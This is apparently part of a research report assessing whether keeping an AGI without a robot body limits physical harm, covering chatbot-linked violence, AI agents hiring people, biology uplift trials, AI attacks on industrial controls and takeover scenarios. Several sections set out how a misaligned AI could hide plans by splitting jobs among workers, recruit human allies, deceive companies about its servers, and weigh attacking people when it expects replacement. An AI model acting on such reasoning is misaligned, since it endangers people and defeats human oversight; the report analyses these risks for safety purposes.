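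We should be careful about inferring causes from cases like these. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so some people who would have become violent anyway will have talked to one first. P should include only the injuries that would not have happened without the system. Estimating it would require knowing what the chatbot wrote, how the person changed over time, and what similar people do without a chatbot.

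Even a small contribution from chatbots could make P exceed the direct harm from today's robots at work, though. Eleven victims died in under a year in the attacks in Florida and British Columbia and the killing of Adams. If just two of those deaths would not have happened without a chatbot, that would be more than the 1.6 deaths a year that Layne found among American workers in robot accidents. The comparison is rough, since one attack was in Canada and chatbots have far more users than factories have robots.

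Jabbour and Janapa Reddi's claim is hard to refute because it includes the word "generally". Nearly all conversations with chatbots injure nobody, and that would be true even if the plaintiffs won every case. But a single finding that a chatbot caused a death would refute their stronger claim that a virtual agent's impact stays in the digital realm.

If the allegations are right, none of this required a hostile AI. The Florida complaint describes a product that accepted its user's framing and kept the conversation going, which is closer to an accident than to a misaligned plan. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* describes how users demanded the return of a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had withdrawn partly because it flattered people too much. That model was not trying to build a following, and a system that did try could presumably do better.

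Neither a shared virtual world nor a computer-only agent prevents this kind of harm, because both let vulnerable people talk to the system. Protection has to come from how the system responds and from the people who monitor it. OpenAI says that it is training ChatGPT to recognize conversations that could lead to violence, and that human reviewers check flagged accounts to decide whether to notify the authorities. Tumbler Ridge shows that this last step can fail even when the earlier ones work.

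### Hired hands

A system can also pay people to do physical jobs. It needs money, a place to advertise, and a way to check the result, such as a photograph. The website RentAHuman has offered the last two since February 2026. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location there, and AI agents can search the list, assign tasks and pay in cryptocurrency. Early tasks included holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it ($100), taking photographs ($5), and collecting a registered package from a post office. The article describes the platform as probably a gimmick.

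For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them, or 32.7 percent, had come through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary web page. This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them, because a person can use those channels too. A program can also operate the web page, so the true share of automated offers could be higher. The best candidates for independent action by an AI were an account named after a coding assistant, which advertised parts of its work, and an agent called "Clawdia", which requested an urgent delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human behind either.

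Later reports also suggest much publicity and little work. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, cites an analysis of 779 offers, which found that people had created about 87 percent of them. Parolari also describes a job that the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler arranged, in which a worker earned $70 for standing in the centre of Budapest for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls the platform's success "symbolic for now".

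An agent with a few hundred dollars would have little difficulty finding someone to collect a box. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, although some registered workers have received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid. The 303 offers that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had received 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per offer. The median pay was $25 per worker.

The system might not even have to pay people. The discussion on If Anyone Builds It mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Money is evidently not the main limit on a system's ability to act through people.

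So far, the abuse on RentAHuman looks more like fraud than violence. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious offers into six classes: credential fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. Of these, reconnaissance could serve a physical attack. They found direct evidence of people using the platform for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents exceeding their owners' wishes. They found no example of an attacker hijacking somebody's agent to hire workers, though they think the design allows it.

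An agent could also injure workers through ordinary mistakes. If it sends a courier up an unsafe staircase, the courier takes the physical risk that a robot would otherwise have taken.

A system in a shared virtual world cannot hire people if it has no money and no access to outside websites, but it can still ask the users it meets for favours. A computer-only agent has the most opportunity to act through people. Its operators can reduce that opportunity by withholding payment accounts or approving each job themselves. RentAHuman's documentation allows for a person to approve payments, so such a check would not require a new kind of platform.

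### Technical help for someone who intends harm

Some people already want to hurt others and lack only the skill. A system with only a virtual body could teach them how, and they could then carry out the physical harm themselves. If such a person is an ordinary customer, the system is neither misaligned nor compromised, because he was allowed to use it and it did what he asked, although he may have had to trick it into answering.

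Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to cause harm. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles, which together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet without AI, and 77 to a group that could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They arranged for these models to run without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

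Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent) and got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

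A result of "no significant difference" can mean that AI doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to detect the help. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group actually succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered people or substantially helped them, but a fivefold benefit looks unlikely for those models and users.

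The study doesn't settle the question for later systems. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the spring of 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues were using newer models from both companies in their experiments. If wrong sequences were one of the obstacles, a model that makes fewer mistakes should help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, and say that specialized biology models and automated laboratory tools could change the result.

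Users may improve as well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which beginners solved biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help, so better questions could make even an old model more useful. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

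Manual skill probably explains much of the large gap between these two results. Answering a question on a screen takes no practice in keeping cells free of contamination. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites Hong's trial for hands-on work and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical execution. It also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance makes the mid-2025 result less reassuring, but a beginner would still have to carry out the steps. A newer trial in a physical laboratory would be much more informative than another test on a computer.

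Hong's trial also left out some difficulties of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials or avoid attention, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks. The figures may overstate how often a beginner would succeed outside the trial and understate how much a later AI would help. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they concern different quantities.

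A system in a shared virtual world can still cause physical harm through people if users can ask it questions, since advice from an avatar is as useful as advice from a chat window. Designers could limit what the system knows or screen its answers, but they could do the same for a computer-only agent.

### Is the person in between a safeguard?

In each of these routes, a person performs the physical act and can refuse, so it is reasonable to count that person as a safeguard. A porter who receives an absurd instruction will often question it, while a robot arm would carry it out. This safeguard works best against accidents, because a system that has merely made a mistake has no reason to hide anything and would benefit from the porter pointing it out.

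Limiting an AGI to a virtual body can also prevent harm when the people it relies on lack the skill to carry out the task. Most of Hong's participants failed even though they were willing and had help. This protection is weaker when the person is an expert, and it will shrink if AI becomes better at teaching practical skills.

If a system is trying to cause harm, whether a person refuses to help depends largely on who that person is. *Memetic Judo #2* lists people who do not know that they are working for an AI, people who believe it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm themselves. Only some of these people would refuse if they understood the plan. Someone who wants to kill will not be put off by learning that the advice is dangerous. Someone who is delusional may believe that he is defending himself, as Soelberg's estate alleges he did. Human refusal is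 most valuable as a safeguard with ordinary, decent people, and a system would have to hide its plan from them to get their help.

Dividing the work is an obvious way to do that. A courier who carries a sealed parcel, or a worker who photographs a doorway, sees a normal job. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only the task description, not the larger objective. The workers also can't tell who employs them. The platform's data labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 offers, including every offer that came through a software channel.

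Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose that 90 percent of workers would recognize a harmful job if they saw all of it, so that it has a 10 percent chance of getting past a single worker. Now divide it into five parts, each of which would make only 5 percent of workers suspicious. If the workers judge independently, the chance that none of them suspects anything is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

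Dividing the job among more workers also adds people who might notice. With 20 parts, the chance that nobody notices falls to 36 percent, and with about 45 it is no better than with the undivided job. The method also depends on every part looking harmless. If one part can't be disguised, the person who gets it is as good a safeguard as someone given the whole job.

However, a worker's suspicion is not enough to stop the plan. A worker who turns down the job leaves it open for the next applicant, and a typical offer on RentAHuman had 29 applicants. Refusing protects other people only if the worker also reports the offer to someone who can act on it, and that person does. No such action followed when OpenAI's staff flagged the account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

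The platform can notice patterns more easily than any single worker. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 offers with one false alarm, and they found no such screening in place. They wrote the rules after labelling the same offers by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Because the rules examine each offer separately, they would miss a plan whose parts are all innocent. A platform would have to compare an employer's offers over time to catch such a plan, and an agent could avoid the comparison by using several accounts or platforms.

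## Can it cause physical harm through connected machines?

A system that takes control of a machine over a network can cause physical harm without relying on people, who might refuse the job or report it. This kind of harm is M in the model, and withholding a robot body does not reduce it. M depends on how many machines accept commands over a network, how well their owners protect them, and how much an intruder has to know to do damage with them.

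### From the office to the pump

A waterworks, for example, may use an electric pump to fill a tank. The pump's controls are operational technology (OT), which the UK government's *Cyber security vulnerabilities of operational technologies* describes as programmable hardware and software for monitoring, controlling and managing industrial operations. A command normally passes through four stages before any water moves.

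1. On the office network, staff read mail, pay bills and plan production. Someone there decides that the tank should be fuller tomorrow.
2. On the control network, an operator enters the new level into supervisory software, often called SCADA, which also displays readings from the whole plant.
3. The software sends the new level to a controller, a small, rugged computer near the pump. The controller reads the tank's sensor many times a second, compares the reading with the target, and switches its output on or off.
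4. The output starts the pump's motor, which is the actuator.

An intruder who starts with a stolen mail password usually has to go through the same stages, and the plant's owner can put an obstacle at each. In the office, the usual measures are prompt security updates, strong login checks and staff who watch for intruders. Between the office and the control network, owners install firewalls that let through only a few kinds of traffic, or they don't connect the two at all. Full separation is hard to maintain because managers want production figures, suppliers want to repair equipment remotely, and a contractor can bring in an infected laptop. At the controller, a switch can put a machine under local control so it ignores network commands.

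The remaining defences can be purely mechanical. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, and no network message can change the spring's strength. An interlock on a safety gate cuts the motor's power when someone opens the gate. Some plants use programmable safety controllers for the same job, which are easier to adjust but can have software flaws. A person nearby can also override the system by closing a valve by hand or cutting the power, if they notice the problem in time.

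Most of these last devices work by stopping a machine, so they protect the people beside it better than the people who depend on what it produces. For example, an interlock that shuts down a pump may save a mechanic's hand but leave a hospital without water.

### What people have done with software alone

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the worm most likely arrived on a removable drive. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The security company Symantec thought that five to ten core developers had worked on the worm for about six months, not counting managers and testers. The developers also needed detailed knowledge of the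 plant and probably similar equipment to test the worm on.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had entered the companies' office networks at least six months earlier, using infected Microsoft Office documents, and spent the time studying the systems and collecting passwords. During the attack, several people remotely opened circuit breakers at all three companies within about half an hour. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them.

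Both attacks took a team months of work, much of it spent learning about the target. An AGI that can run many fast copies of itself could do the team's work itself and learn about the target faster. The attack on Natanz also needed someone to carry the drive inside, so an AGI attacking a plant that is well isolated from outside networks may have to work through people as well as connected machines.

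More recently, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings, flooding the compressors with liquid refrigerant and destroying them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending commands to industrial controllers has been easy for years, and that attackers mostly lack engineering knowledge, such as which valve positions will destroy a compressor. In the same quarter, analysts took apart ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants. An error made it delete itself before it did anything, and its author had never written the code meant to open a valve. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky called many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

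If such attacks have been rare because attackers lacked the knowledge, that protection won't last against an AGI, which could learn refrigeration engineering as it could any other subject.

Sabotage can also bypass the control network. Help Net Security describes fast16, a program whose core parts date from 2005, which corrupted the results of engineering simulations without any sign of error. An AI that only answers engineering questions could mislead its users in the same way, and they would build the fault into a machine themselves.

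### Tests of AI against control systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. The Decoder describes its target as the kind of control technology that power plants and factories use. Cooling Tower is one of AISI's "ranges", practice networks in which experts have planted a chain of weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out the whole attack by itself, reading and writing up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

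Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete the Cooling Tower range in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

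With only ten attempts, that result fits a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. Even a modest rate might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance and failures had no consequences, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time. But in a real plant, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and lead the owner to block the attacker's access. Cooling Tower had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for triggering alerts.

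The result also doesn't show how a model would fare without the initial access that AISI provided, or without a chain of weaknesses prepared in advance. A real plant's operators might notice odd readings and switch to manual control. Even if they didn't, a relief valve might prevent the damage. A simulated network can't show whether a particular real machine would break or who would be near it.

AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a better-protected office network that simulates a company doing commercial research and has no planted route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of its research systems in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Zero Energy contains no industrial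 machinery, but the test is still relevant because Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary IT in April.

The test network had automated protection but no one monitoring it, and a security team would have had many hours to notice the intruder. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

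In a test published in October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had AI models attack real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The laboratory stood in for a factory and contained hundreds of devices, including controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no technical documents. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

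Firewalls, separate networks and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found another way. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that the models had to wait for human approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical effect. That rule kept the laboratory safe, but a misaligned or stolen system would have no reason to follow it in a real plant. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. It called its findings preliminary and did not name the two models it used.

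Other results are less impressive. Researchers at the security company Forescout successfully used AI to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another, but TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the work needed a lot of expert help and more than $500 in model fees. It also reports that an attempt to go further permanently disabled the controller, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the machine. Another firm, Frenos, gave ten models information about water and power systems and asked for plans of attack. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans in about 90 percent of attempts, but that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have.

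Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organizations, including a water utility in the Monterrey region. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified, without being told, a system that might lead to the utility's controls. Investigators at the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attempt to reach those controls succeeded. The attack predates the release of the models that solved Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, so it is weak evidence about what newer models could do. Attackers have also disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

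Even if a developer keeps its own AGI in a virtual body, an attacker can download another developer's model instead of stealing the most advanced system. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap looked wider in Frenos's tests of industrial planning, where the strongest open-weight model succeeded in only 36.2 percent of attempts.

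### Operating a body it was never given

Taking over a robot is of limited use to a system that can't operate it, and a model that has only worked with text, pictures and code might be unable to control its movements.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) first tested how much Claude could help people operate a robot. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split at random into two teams that each had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first by remote control and finally by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which the other team needed a hint from the organizers to do. The Claude model of the time could not do the tasks alone because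 it got stuck at the same step.

In a second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human partner. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model's times are averages over three trials.

| Who programmed the robot | Four tasks that both human teams finished | All five programming tasks compared | Lines of code |
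|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Each row has only one human team, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but going from failure to under ten minutes in less than a year is a large change. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics.

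Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with poor control. After some practice, people with a hand controller could correct the robot whenever the ball rolled off course. The tasks also did not require the model to work out the low-level control of the legs, one of the harder parts of robotics. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely program the fetching with more time and supporting software.

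Fetching a ball may be too high a standard for judging danger, though. During the first experiment, people on the team with Claude made an arithmetic mistake and told their robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for the people at the table until the organizer grabbed it and switched it off. Running into someone evidently takes much less skill than returning a ball, and a person couldn't stop a car by grabbing it. The engineering knowledge that protects a refrigeration plant gives little protection here.

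An intruder may be able to cause harm through a robot without touching its motor controls. Robots that run on large AI models may draw on web pages, stored memories and messages from other robots. Liu and colleagues point out that such text can acquire "physical authority". Someone who alters it can make the robot choose a harmful action, which the robot's own software then carries out. Their survey found comparatively little research on protecting robots' memory, networks and communication with one another.

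### More machines, and which arrangement keeps them out of reach

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to take control of. The same argument applies to connected cars, industrial plants and automated laboratories. The laboratories could also supply the hands-on skill that most of the beginners in Hong's trial lacked.

As a rough model,

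M = N × p × h

where N is the number of machines the system could reach, p is the yearly chance that it takes over a given machine and uses it harmfully, and h is the average harm when it does. If p and h stay the same, twice as many machines mean twice as much expected harm. More capable AI would raise p, while better interlocks would lower h.

The average doesn't show whether the system would take over a few machines at a time or many at once, which matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 connected cars and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being taken over. The expected number is one car a year. If the cars all have different software, most years will bring none, one or two takeovers. If they all run the same software with the same flaw, the system takes over all 10,000 cars in one year out of 10,000 and none in the other years. M is the same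 in both cases, but a regulator who looked only at past incidents would almost certainly see a perfect record in the second.

An AGI in a sealed virtual world can't send commands to machine controllers outside it as long as the seal holds. The separation has to exist in the wiring as well as in the design of the simulated world. If the simulation runs on a server that shares a network with a plant's computers, only software and firewalls keep the AGI away from them.

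A shared virtual world does not by itself let the system control machines directly. The system could do so if designers let users connect devices to that world, for instance so that an avatar could guide a household robot. Without such a connection, it could cause harm through a machine only by asking a user to operate it.

A computer-only agent with internet access may be able to reach connected machines from the start. Its operators can limit which addresses it can contact and keep it off control networks. These limits protect well against accidents, because an agent that mistakes a working waterworks for a training exercise can't damage it without a connection. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, since in 2026 AI agents under test did get into real organizations' computers. But a misaligned agent may look for a way around the limits, and an attacker who has stolen the agent can run it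 without them. In those cases, people near a plant have to rely on the plant's own defences, such as relief valves, which work the same way whoever sent the command.

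## Does dependence on human labour rule out the worst outcomes?

Most of humanity would survive the injuries and attacks described so far. A second argument for withholding robot bodies concerns worse outcomes, in which an AGI kills everyone or takes control permanently. Computers wear out and need electricity. People mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and replace the failed servers, and an AGI without robots can do none of this. If it destroyed humanity, the power would fail and the AGI would stop running soon afterwards. On this view, even a badly misaligned AGI without robots has a reason to keep people alive.

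AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy. An AGI that had read every manual in a chip factory might still be unable to run the factory.

Chalmers wanted to keep a system from acting on people. The argument here is that a system's need for human labour would protect people even if the system could act on them.

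### Unable, or without a reason?

An AGI's dependence on human labour mainly supports the claim that it has no reason to destroy humanity, not that it is unable to. For example, an AGI that needs the power grid may still be able to shut it down.

The argument assumes that the AGI will hold back because it wants to continue existing, or has a goal that it can only achieve by continuing to exist. Amodei imagines systems that might not fit this assumption, which he offers as examples of the odd conclusions a system could reach, not as predictions. One might decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals. Another might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat all the other players. Such a system might not care whether its servers were running a month later.

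An attacker who has stolen the system may not care whether it survives. Amodei mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax and Ebola. A similar group would hardly be deterred by the prospect of losing a data centre. In an accident, nobody weighs the consequences, so that prospect would not be a deterrent either.

Even a misaligned system that does want to survive might take the risk. AI Impacts argues that it would first have to test whether it could recreate its entire supply chain, because otherwise it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tried. But waiting is also a gamble if its developers may retrain or replace it. Let q be the chance that it could sustain itself without people, and w the chance that it survives with its goals intact if it waits. If it values the first outcome at A and the second at W, it has a reason to attack only when

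q × A > w × W

Suppose q is 0.1. If the system expects to stay in use, with w at 0.9, it would have to value a world without people more than nine times as highly as the one it has. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, so that w is also 0.1, any preference for a world without people is enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that dependence deters a secure system much better than one that expects to be replaced soon.

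### What extinction would require

In May 2025, the American research organization RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by examining nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

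The team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Disease was a more plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

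Ordinary global warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move toward the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

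1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society began to collapse.

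Under the fourth requirement, dependence affects what an AI can do as well as what it has reason to do. If an AI released a pathogen and then lost its power supply as the cities emptied, it could not go after the isolated survivors. Dependence would have prevented extinction, but it would not have saved the other eight billion people.

The requirement seems weaker for the industrial gases. An AI would need people to produce them for years without inspectors noticing, but the gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. For this route, finding willing or deceived workers beforehand matters more than being able to do without them afterwards.

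According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely difficult to carry out. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to. The team examined three known threats, so its results don't cover a weapon nobody has thought of yet. Lacking a robot body is not among the listed obstacles. The second capability is control of machines, which could belong to anybody, and only the fourth requires something like a robot workforce.

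### Three replies about getting hands

Amodei calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the idea that AI could take over the world. He replies that AI systems could take control of existing robots, including self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build their own fleet. He doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He adds in a footnote that AIs could manipulate or pay large numbers of people.

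Taking over cars would not end an AI's dependence on human labour. A hijacked car can run people over, but it can't replace a transformer or polish a silicon wafer. Most robots in use can't either. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and none of those will keep a power station running. An AI could do enormous damage with today's machines and still have no way to sustain itself. Amodei's point about research and new fleets is a better reply to the dependence argument, but that route takes time, and someone has to build the first factories.

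If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a much more intelligent AI could do more with the same machines. It might not have to steal them, since companies could put AIs in charge of whole fleets. These points make it likely that a capable AI with internet access could get some means of acting in the physical world, but they don't show that this would be enough to replace human industry. If it weren't, the AI would still need living people, as a crime boss in prison does.

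Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". A pathogen made there could kill the people who run the power stations, but the AI would still need their work done. To stop depending on people, it would need something like engineered organisms that could build and repair its equipment. Nobody has made anything close to that, and people disagree sharply about whether a superintelligence could design it with few experiments. If it could, withholding robots would offer almost no protection against extinction.

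Holden Karnofsky's reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes a computer-only agent with roughly human abilities, not a superintelligence. Training such an agent takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

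People could switch off the servers if they noticed a revolt, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first look for property where they could run without being shut down. Human allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, in exchange for money or promises of good treatment later. The AIs might also trick a company into believing that its servers were doing useful work. They could then use this base to recruit more people, develop weapons, and arrange for factories to make robots with hidden flaws that let the AIs take control of them.

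The sceptics have a good case that raising an army would be much harder for AIs than renting servers. A large factory needs permits, deliveries, and thousands of skilled workers who would see what they were making. Building on a remote island would avoid neighbours, but the island would need a port first, and governments would notice the ships. Hundreds of millions of AI copies could do a vast amount of thinking but no physical work. Karnofsky answers that the AIs may not have to build much in secret, because businesses will already have given them control of robots, vehicles and perhaps weapons. His argument is therefore strongest if AI is widely used, and much weaker if most machines still need a human operator.

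### Why thinking faster is not enough

Most physical projects combine thinking with work that takes its own time, such as pouring concrete, growing cells or testing an engine until it breaks. If the thinking takes T years at human speed and the physical work takes B years, an AI that thinks k times as fast finishes in

T / k + B

A ten-year project might consist of four years of thinking and six years of physical work. At 100 times human speed, the upper end of the range Amodei gives, the thinking would take about two weeks, and the project would still take just over six years. Even infinitely fast thought would save only four years. An AI could also shorten the physical work by choosing better experiments and running many at once, but it couldn't speed up a test that has to run for a year.

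*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, applies this kind of reasoning to robots. It assumes that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand soars at the end of 2027, then estimates how many robots the world's factories could be making per year by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Higher rate they consider plausible |
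|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

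Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic. He suggests that the world could make a billion humanoids a year, possibly within five years after they become good enough to replace human labour, mainly by converting car factories. He expects the cost of a humanoid to fall from about $100,000 to under $10,000. Solar energy costs fell by 20 percent with every doubling of production. His cost estimate is reasonable if production grows roughly a thousandfold, because ten doublings at that rate would bring the price down to about $10,700.

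The production estimate is harder to believe. If factories were making ten million humanoids a year after three years, as Denain and Rivière consider plausible, they would have to multiply their output by ten in each of the next two years to reach a billion. Among the wartime industries that Denain and Rivière list, American synthetic rubber grew fastest, at 4.65 times a year, and took four years to build from near zero. Todd reasons from the amount of material that car factories process, which is little evidence of where the gears would come from.

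Robots that build other robots could make robot production grow faster than history or today's supply of gears suggests. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this out and assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, so their figures are not an upper limit on what an AGI could achieve. They estimate that building ten million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. In the early years, an AGI that wanted to stop depending on people would therefore need many of them to build the robots that would replace them. The AGI could tell these workers what they were building, and would have to mislead them only about who would eventually control the robots.

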